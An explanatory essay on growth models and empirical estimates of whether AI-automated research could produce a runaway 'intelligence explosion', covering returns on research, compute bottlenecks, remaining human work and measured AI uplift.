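The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.8, doubling the researchers multiplies the rate by only about 1.74 (2^0.8), because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.

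The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in percentage growth, which comes from dividing both sides by *A*:

growth rate of *A* = *k* · *R*^λ / *A*^β

This is Bostrom's ratio, with a formula for effort in the numerator and one for resistance in the denominator. If β is 0.6 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.5 times as long as the one before. Human researchers can keep up a steady pace only if their number keeps growing. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because a growing population made up for the increasing difficulty.

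### When AI does the research

Suppose now that AI systems can do this research as well as people, and that a company runs them on a fixed stock of computers, *C*. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labor is *C* times *A*. (This assumes that a change that makes a model cheaper to train also makes it cheaper to run by the same factor, which need not be true.) Putting *C* · *A* in place of *R* gives:

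growth rate of *A* = *k* · *C*^λ · *A*^(λ−β)

Each gain in efficiency now adds researchers, which speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which slows progress by an amount that depends on β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, and the loop runs away. If they are equal, growth is exponential at a steady rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, even though machines are doing all the work.

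Equivalently, λ/β must be greater than 1. This ratio, the return on research, is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run when research effort doubles once. If it is above 1, each doubling of the AI workforce leads to more than one further doubling.

The difference between λ and β determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Suppose the first takes six months and λ is 0.8. If β is 0.6, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. The whole infinite series then takes a finite time, 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. If β is 1.0, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the total time grows without limit.

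| Doublings completed | Total gain in efficiency | Time if β = 0.6 | Time if β = 0.8 | Time if β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 23 months | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 20 | about 1,000,000-fold | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |

For the first year or so, an observer could hardly tell these cases apart. The second doubling takes 5.2 months in one and 6.9 in another, and measurements of algorithmic efficiency are far too imprecise to detect this difference reliably. The twentieth doubling takes 13 days in the faster case and nearly seven years in the slower one.

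More computers would make progress faster but would not change whether it speeds up or slows down over time. Doubling *C* makes every doubling of efficiency 1.74 times as fast, which cuts the 46 months to about 27, but each doubling still takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If β is 1.0, doubling *C* also makes progress faster, but it still slows down over time.

The equation describes a growing number of equally capable AI researchers. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and says that nobody has yet modeled an intelligence explosion. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. But it is a lower bound only if extra copies can do whatever the research requires. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability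 in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of students would, the equation overstates what many mediocre AI researchers could achieve together.

### Why no real system reaches infinity

When β is 0.6, efficiency in the model doubles infinitely many times within 46 months, and so becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. One reason not to expect it is that efficiency probably has a ceiling. Exponential growth in nature is usually the early part of an S-shaped curve, and faster growth may end the same way. The equation could still be accurate over a very wide range before it failed.

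The speed of a takeoff depends heavily on how high the ceiling is. In the example, a ceiling at 32 times today's efficiency would end the acceleration after about two years, when efficiency still took three and a half months to double. With a ceiling at a million times today's efficiency, the same loop would take three years to produce the first thousandfold gain and under nine months to produce the next. Vinge would have called most of that transition soft, but its last few months would leave people very little time to correct mistakes.

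The other obstacle is the time each pass through the loop takes. Researchers, human or artificial, have to build a better system and start using it before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this interval the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite however large the gains become.

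Reaching infinity in a finite time requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and quickly. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so infinitely many generations can never be completed. If they take a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the whole infinite series is over in about 20 months, and adding the same gain in each generation would be enough to reach infinity. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero.

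This rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth. Suppose each generation takes a month and squares the efficiency of the last. An efficiency of 2 becomes 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536, and exceeds four billion after five months. Ord argues that growth of this kind, faster than exponential but always finite, is the default once a model includes the time each generation takes. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also distinguishes growth that reaches infinity from fast growth that stays finite, and looks for limits, such as power and bandwidth, that operators could measure.

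The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had warned about such infinities in one of the earliest models of the loop. He started from the observation that computing power halved in price about every four years, and assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once machines could do the same work, a fixed budget would buy more of these artificial scientists every year, and they would make the next ones cheaper still:

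growth of the scientific community = yearly spending × computing power per dollar

growth rate of computing power per dollar = constant × size of the community

Solomonoff calculated that the community would become infinite in 4.6 years if a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that spending, it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, largely because the same budget buys more computing power as prices fall.

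In Jones's terms, Solomonoff set λ to 1 (no duplicated effort) and β to 0 (no increase in difficulty), which makes a runaway almost inevitable. He knew that the weak point was the assumption that prices would keep falling, which had so far required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He instead predicted a scientific community at least 100 times larger within about 11 years of the machines matching the human one.

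### Adding up the loops

In Jones's equation, efficiency affects its own growth directly, and once AI does the research it also does so through labor. Real AI development has many more paths. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a general rule for combining them. They draw the process as a diagram in which each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when that input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. The rule has three steps:

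1. Follow each path that leads from efficiency back to the speed at which efficiency improves, and multiply the elasticities along it.
2. Add up the results for all the paths.
3. Compare the sum with 1. Above 1, progress keeps accelerating with no growth in outside inputs. At exactly 1, it is exponential. Below 1, it slows down.

The threshold is 1 because a growth rate is a percentage. If efficiency rises by 1 percent, the absolute speed of improvement also has to rise by 1 percent to keep the growth rate constant.

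In Jones's equation with AI labor, the direct path has an elasticity of 1 − β. The path through labor has an elasticity of λ, because 1 percent more efficiency gives 1 percent more AI researchers, who raise the speed of improvement by λ percent. The sum, 1 − β + λ, is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. In the worked cases, the sum is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 for the runaway and 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 for the slowdown.

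The rule is more useful for a loop that passes through AI ability. In the main loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms make a model more capable, and the more capable model helps find better algorithms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more capability raises the speed of improvement by 0.6 percent. This loop contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Adding a direct effect of 0.4 gives 0.7, so progress slows. If models become twice as useful to researchers, the loop contributes 0.6 and the sum reaches the threshold of 1. A company can therefore approach the threshold gradually while its AI systems do only part of the research, and full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for crossing it. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loops are still too weak for a runaway but are getting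 stronger.

Elasticities can also fall, so a loop can start to run away and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think one is likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose training needs two calculations that take the same amount of compute, and AI systems keep reducing the compute needed for one of them. Even if that amount falls to zero, training still takes half as much compute as before. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can improve only twofold.

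A runaway might also be limited to certain abilities, as Chalmers's restated argument allowed. The loop requires only AI systems that are good at finding better algorithms, and a computer can often check those algorithms. Abilities that are harder to check might keep improving at an ordinary pace.

So far the stock of computers has been held fixed. In practice, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more computers and data, which produce better AI. When several inputs accumulate together, the simple sum no longer works. The exact test uses a table of how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other. For the loop to run away, the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number calculated from it, must be greater than 1. This wider loop could run away even if the one through algorithms could not, but it is slower because people have to build the chips and power stations.

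### How fast a loop can amplify

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently reached a similar threshold. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of disease. It plays the same role as the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's example of Fermi's reactor. In the standard equation with AI labor, it is λ/β, which gives 1.33 and 0.8 for the two worked cases.

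In Burtsev's model, the delay before an improvement leads to better research limits the speed of a runaway. More researchers and computers make a runaway loop amplify faster, but however much a company spends, a small extra gain cannot multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.33 and a six-month cycle, an extra 1 percent of capability becomes at most 1.33 percent after one cycle, and at most about 18 times its original size after five years. Faster growth requires a shorter cycle or stronger feedback, and a takeoff in days would require an enormous change in one of them.

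Burtsev also found that sharing between companies can cause a runaway. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads to later gains 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.5 times as large at the other. Neither company would run away alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but together they would, because each gain leads to later gains totaling 1.2 times its size. Hanson had argued that leaks between competitors would keep any one project from racing ahead. In Burtsev's model, leaks could also make the whole industry accelerate when no single company could, which would be harder for any one company to stop.

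### Waiting for experiments

The runaway condition assumed that adding AI researchers would always speed up progress, even with the same computers. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company has a million AI researchers and only enough chips to run a hundred experiments at once, most of the researchers will have to wait.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiment compute, that is, how easily one can replace the other. If it is zero, research needs the two in a fixed ratio, like one driver per truck, and extra labor without extra compute achieves nothing. The higher the elasticity, the more easily researchers can substitute thought for testing, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or learning from small experiments what would otherwise require large ones.

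Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when an AI company with a fixed stock of chips would see a runaway. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

- If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, a runaway requires only that λ is greater than β, as before.
- If it is exactly 1, λ times the weight of labor in research has to be greater than β.
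- If it is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as research advances.

With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, the loop runs away if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is above 1. At exactly 1, it runs away only if labor has more than three-quarters of the weight in research, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Below 1, it doesn't run away, because a fixed number of chips limits research output. If the elasticity is 0.5 and a company starts with equal amounts of labor and compute, equally weighted, even unlimited labor can only double its research output. Progress speeds up once, then slows again as ideas get harder to find.

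The last condition nearly rules out a runaway. If ideas got easier to find as research advanced, a fixed team of human researchers would already have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

The result depends on the elasticity staying below 1 however plentiful AI labor becomes. Better researchers might replace experiments with methods no human team has tried. On the other hand, the experiments that matter may need more computing power as models grow. If a method has to be tested at close to full size, better algorithms do not help, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and the final model in the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from company data depending on whether they counted raw computing power or the number of near-full-size experiments it could support.

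### Work that stays with people

A similar ceiling applies when people still have to do part of the research. Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI systems can do and some that only people can do. Suppose a company automates nine-tenths of the tasks and has unlimited AI labor for them. Its human researchers can all move to the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human effort. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, total output rises tenfold and no further. If people still have to do half the tasks, output at most doubles.

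With *L* human researchers, a share *h* of tasks that only they can do, and an elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) between tasks, the greatest possible research output is:

*L* / *h*^(1/(1−σ))

Fixed proportions are the case where σ is 0. When σ is 0.5, doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. The maximum increase is then 100-fold if people still do a tenth of the tasks, and fourfold if they still do half. The ceiling therefore depends strongly on σ, but for any σ below 1 it is finite as long as people have some essential task left to do.

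A person working with a computer is the same case with a human staff of one. In the earlier example, the person did half the work, so even an infinitely fast machine could only halve the design time. This is the twofold limit on speedup for a half share in fixed proportions.

Under the formula, the pair can raise the limit in two ways. It can reduce *h* by giving the machine more of the tasks, which moves it towards Vinge's AI route, or it can raise *L* by making the person better at the tasks that remain. A brain implant or drug that doubled the person's output on those tasks would double the limit, but only once. For a runaway by that route, each generation of enhanced people would have to produce the next enhancement, with gains large enough to outpace the increasing difficulty.

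Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulated what happens as the share of work left to people shrinks. He used Jones's equation for progress in software and hardware, let AI take over more tasks as it improved, and allowed the tasks not yet automated to hold back the rest. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive work, by economic value, to AI that could automate all of it.

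Davidson guessed that the more capable AI would take about 10,000 times as much "effective compute" to train, a measure that multiplies the computing power used by the quality of the algorithms. In his full model, closing that gap took about 12 years if people did all the research and about five if AI helped. He then ran the model many times with different inputs and got a median of about three years. A tenth of the runs gave less than 0.8 years and a tenth gave more than 12.5.

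These inputs date from 2023, so the comparison between 12 years and five is now more useful than either figure. The comparison doesn't show that the loop would run away, because spending on chips keeps growing in the simulation. But Davidson's work suggests that partial automation can greatly shorten a transition, well before anyone knows whether the loop could sustain itself.

### The weaker of two returns

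Tadepalli asks what it would take for the loop to run away if some human work always remained but its share kept shrinking. He distinguishes progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform at all. Each has its own return on research, and whether the loop runs away depends on the weaker return.

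If only efficiency improves, the company gets an enormous AI workforce for some tasks but has to wait for its human staff to do the others. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest essential activity comes to limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same number of AI researchers has to cover all of it. Progress then slows because new ideas keep getting harder to find while the workforce stays the same size.

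The efficiency return is λ/β, the same ratio as before, if *A* now stands for efficiency in Tadepalli's sense. The capability return also depends on how fast human work disappears. Let μ (mu) be the percentage by which the human-only share shrinks when efficiency rises by 1 percent. Then:

capability return = (λ/β) × μ / (1−σ)

The loop runs away only if both returns are greater than 1. With λ at 0.8, β at 0.6 and σ at 0.5, the efficiency return is 1.33. If each tenfold gain in efficiency halves the share of work that only people can do, μ is about 0.3, the capability return is 0.8 and progress eventually slows down. If each fourfold gain halves that share, μ is 0.5, the capability return is 1.33 and the loop runs away. People still have some work to do throughout the runaway, but their share shrinks fast enough that it never holds back the rest for long.

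To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli assumed that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of 96 METR test tasks, he calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.

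His best estimate of the capability return was 3.45, far above the threshold, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return was only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. He drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warned that this isn't the probability of a runaway, because the ranges reflect only how much published estimates disagree. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws, and he found that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

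Tadepalli concludes that efforts to prevent a runaway should focus on slowing progress in efficiency. At his best estimate, lowering the efficiency return by about 6 percent would be enough. But the range runs from less than half the threshold to more than twice it, so a 6 percent cut could easily be unnecessary or far too weak.

The estimate for capability is less certain than its distance from the threshold suggests. An experienced person may need only an afternoon to decide which research direction to pursue, so under Tadepalli's assumption a model with a time horizon of a few hours could already do it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do days of engineering but were poor at such choices. If the work left to people is hard for reasons other than its length, a growing time horizon is weak evidence of how fast that work is disappearing.

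Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, counting only what is used to run the AI researchers. Progress could therefore slow even if both of his conditions hold, because the researchers would all be waiting to run experiments on the same chips.

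## Estimates of the loop's strength from past research

In the growth models, a runaway depends above all on the return on research, λ/β, which has to be above 1. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the rate at which a technology improves by the growth rate of the research effort put into it. If efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, the return is 2. The hard part is deciding what counts as effort and showing that the effort caused the progress.

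### Ever more researchers for the same growth

The best-known estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones (who had published the equation in 1995) and two other economists. They compared research effort with total factor productivity (the part of economic output that growth in labor and capital does not explain) in the United States from 1948 to 2014. They measured effort by dividing national investment in intellectual property by a typical researcher's pay, which they approximated with the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

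Research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year and productivity by 1.41 percent. Over the whole period, effort rose nearly thirtyfold and productivity about two and a half times, so steady progress required ever more researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimated the return at about 0.32. If AI research had the same return, and λ were 1 as they assumed, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the last, even with machines doing all the work.

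Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalyzed the same data and found it much less informative than it looks. Effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation was 0.974, which makes it nearly impossible to separate the benefit of extra researchers (λ) from the growing difficulty of the problems (β). For that purpose, the 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not reject, at the usual significance level, the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

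Hardly anyone believes that hypothesis, but the result means that the figure of 0.32 depends on whether Bloom and colleagues chose the right measure of effort. They knew this was a problem. They had wanted to study the falling price of light, for example, but gave up because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they saw no way to add it up.

### Returns in software

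Software is a closer comparison for AI than the whole economy is, and Erdil and colleagues had unusually good data on one program, the open-source chess engine Stockfish. They measured Stockfish's efficiency by how much less computing time a new version needed to play as well as an old one. They measured effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day on the project's shared testing platform.

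Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4, which would clearly imply a runaway. But the division is valid only once both have settled into steady exponential growth. A young project can improve quickly for years because it still has easy ideas to try, and the division wrongly attributes those gains to the growth in effort. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to about 255 measurements, they estimated a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which implies a probable slowdown.

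The chess result is also awkward to apply to AI because each test uses computing power. The 0.83 is therefore partly a return on experiment compute, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could not increase its experiment compute just by running more AI researchers.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. They started from a very wide range of possible returns and calculated how far the data narrowed it.

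| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Return on research (median) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

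All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes a return below 1, and the data for that field are the weakest. Erdil and colleagues based its doubling time on a claim in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and they assumed that hardware doubled every two years. The medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are almost the same as those from simple division. That method overstated the chess return nearly threefold, and richer data might well lower these figures too.

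Counting only people as research effort can also make the return on their work look too high. If researchers also had far more computing power each year, some of the progress came from the computers. Erdil and colleagues list this among the ways a measure of effort can go wrong.

### How fast AI algorithms improve

For AI itself, the most widely used figure comes from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 22,000-fold gain in total. They statistically compared models of different dates and sizes, and credited better algorithms with the improvement that extra computing power and data did not explain.

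In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which discoveries had produced this gain. They trained a small language model with and without several well-known improvements, such as better ways of adjusting the model's numbers during training. Each improvement on its own less than doubled efficiency. All of them together, including the move to a new type of network, made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for improvements they had not tested raised the total to about 76-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

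Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation by repeating the comparison at different scales. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, which process text one word after another. The Transformer, which replaced them, processes all the words of a passage in parallel. When the researchers trained both types with increasing amounts of computing power, the Transformer's advantage grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers estimated the advantage at 352-fold by extending the trend to the computing power that notable models typically used in 2023.

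Another gain that depends on scale came in 2022, when researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text used to train them. Correcting the balance gave a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale, and everything else gave about 2.6-fold. The total gain is roughly 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of it (measured in logarithms, so that successive multiplications add up). For a small training run, the total gain over the same period was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

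The dispute matters because a runaway, by definition, has to continue when computing power stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that if a company discovered nothing new and simply trained a bigger Transformer every year, its algorithms would appear to improve by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Compared with last year's Transformer, they would not improve at all. Some of the algorithmic progress forecasters have counted may therefore come from buying more chips, and it would end when the purchases did.

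However, the experiments were small, with at most 29 million adjustable numbers in a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues had to extend the trend to more than a million times the computing power at which the fitted curve began. They warn that the totals are sensitive to the slope of that curve, and that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs. They did not test improvements in training data, which might explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold gap between their total and the 22,000.

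Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favored large training runs but suggest a different reason. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for algorithms that would use it well. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that work better at a fixed size, as many university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

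More recent estimates of the pace differ. Cunningham and colleagues list one of 3.5-fold a year for the whole process of making a model, including the stages after its main training, and a February 2026 estimate by Ho of 10-fold. Tadepalli estimated how fast AI was getting cheaper to run, since that determines how many AI researchers can run on a given set of chips. He relied mainly on the falling price of answering a set of graduate-level science questions. He adjusted for better hardware and found that the decline implied a gain of 3.2-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 6.8. Averaging this with three estimates of training efficiency, he got about 2.5-fold.

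Tadepalli divided this rate by the growth in staff at the leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year, to get the return of 1.07 that put his model so close to the threshold. In an appendix, he measures effort in other ways. Counting experiment compute alongside staff lowers the return to about 0.8, while counting all research and engineering staff across the industry, whose number grew by only about 23 percent a year, raises it above 4. Leading companies probably learn from the rest of the field, which favors the broader count, but they also do work that nobody else could afford. The same record of progress can therefore imply a fizzle or a rapid runaway, depending on whose work produced it.

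### Can thinking replace experiments?

A good return is not enough if AI researchers spend their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu used records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily labor can replace experiment compute. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

The method uses prices to estimate how easily companies can substitute computing power for researchers. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute one for the other should now buy far more computing power per employee, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix, however cheap computing power becomes.

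The first estimate uses raw computing power. When wages rose 1 percent relative to the price of computing, research compute per employee rose about 2.6 percent. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above 1, the value that separates good substitutes from poor ones. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop a runaway.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of experiments. If a company's research compute grows tenfold but its largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train, the company can run no more full-size tests than before. They therefore divided research compute by training compute to get the number of near-full-size experiments a company could afford. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that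 extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates differ because, relative to wages, calculations became far cheaper while near-full-size experiments became more expensive, since the largest models grew so fast. Companies used many more calculations per employee, as one would expect if machines were replacing people. But they kept paying for experiments despite the higher price, as they would if they had no substitute for them.

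Both estimates have a serious weakness, since almost no company publishes how much computing power it spends on research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied the same ratio to every company in every year, so the number of near-full-size experiments never changes in their data. The size of a company's training runs also appears on both sides of the equation they fitted, which helps explain why the fit is nearly perfect and leaves little variation for prices to account for. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong."

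The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is also in doubt. Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments used a third as much compute as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, which is about nine times as much for experiments as for training. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimated elasticities if it were the same factor every year, but both could be wrong if companies shifted compute towards experiments over the decade.

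The elasticity estimate of 2.58, which treats labor and compute as good substitutes, is also less secure than it appears. The estimate fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe the results of such checks as similar in kind to the main ones, but in their model, a runaway with an elasticity below 1 would require ideas to get easier to find. They also point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs should not have affected the results, but it changed them enormously.

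Gundlach's experiments are some independent evidence that the size of test models matters. The most valuable discoveries of the decade looked modest in small models, so a company that tested only small ones might have passed them over. Good researchers can still learn a lot from small tests. But even if a test at a thousandth of full size were always enough, the company would get only a thousand times as many experiments, and the shortage would return as its models grew. To avoid this, researchers would have to keep learning to predict from tests at ever smaller fractions of full size, which AI researchers may or may not do better than people.

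Yearly figures for research compute and the size of experiments would show whether Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio is reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which a company gives randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compares their progress. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labor in place of extra staff. An even cheaper method would be to ask a company's research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

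### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it runs today, with AI helping human researchers. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. One point is a small step, equal to the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive models from Anthropic.

Their calculation follows one turn of the loop:

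1. Research effort doubles. Both effort and algorithmic efficiency have been roughly tripling every year, so the return on research is about 1 and efficiency also doubles.
2. Past models show that a doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a doubling of efficiency adds the same.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to make research twice as productive again. That takes a rise of about 15 percent per point.

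They then estimated how much uplift each point had brought in practice. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift, or about 9 percent per point over the 16 points. At that rate, a doubling of research effort leads to a further increase of a little under 50 percent, the next increase is smaller, and the acceleration fades. To reach the threshold, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be about twelvefold.

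Different inputs could easily reverse the comparison between 9 and 15 percent. The table shows the same formula's results with other values, changed one at a time. The efficiency growth rates are all published estimates, but the last three rows are illustrations.

| Assumption changed | Gain per point needed for a runaway |
|---|---|
| None | 15 percent |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | 42 percent |
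| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, large scale) | 18 percent |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 13 percent |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7 percent |
| Research effort doubles each year instead of tripling | 10 percent |
| Research effort quadruples each year | 19 percent |
| A doubling of efficiency adds half as many points | 31 percent |

If Ho's tenfold rate is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 7 percent and the loop has already crossed it. Growth in effort is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues left out the computing power companies use to run AI for their own research, because they had no data on its share of spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues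 assumed, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

The 9 percent estimate is also uncertain, and probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold uplift would give only about 4 percent per point. The fourfold figure also describes how much faster people work, but research needs chips as well as labor. If labor had a third of the weight in research, even a true fourfold uplift would raise research productivity by only about 3 percent per point.

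But an average over 16 points can hide a rapid rise in the gain per point. Suppose the first eight points made researchers 1.5 times as productive as they were at the start, and the next eight made them four times as productive. The recent gain would then be about 12 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were of almost no use to them.

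Their paper also has the information needed for a separate check that does not rely on people's impressions of their own productivity. A more capable model is worth a certain number of extra copies of a weaker one, and estimates from 2023 imply that one point on the index is worth having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. How much this adds to total research depends on how large a part AI researchers play in it, which is roughly indicated by the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI systems. If one point is worth 30 percent more AI researchers, that share would have to be about half for one more point to raise total research by 15 percent. If it is worth 15 percent more, even spending the whole budget on running AI would fall just short. The figures are old, and better models may now be worth many more copies, but the check suggests that companies could report the share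 of research spending that goes to running AI, and outsiders could follow it.

### A more favorable reading

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, judged a runaway much more plausible. They compared rates of progress in several kinds of software with the growth in research effort. Tadepalli gives the resulting range of returns as 1 to 4, nearly all of it above the threshold. Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback from better AI could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even without more chips.

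This does not contradict the 9 percent estimate, because Eth and Davidson asked what would happen once AI systems could do all the research. Doubling efficiency would then double the number of AI researchers, even if a point on the index had helped human staff only a little. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself today but strong enough after full automation.

Eth and Davidson considered two obstacles. Training a new model takes months, and testing new algorithms often takes a lot of computing power. They answered that better algorithms have made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so each could keep getting shorter as the software improved. This argument is good for experiments that can stay the same size, but weaker for those that have to grow with the largest models, because companies have usually used their efficiency gains to make models better. A company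 that becomes four times as efficient can train an equally good model in a quarter of the time, or a better one in the same time, but it cannot get the full benefit of both.

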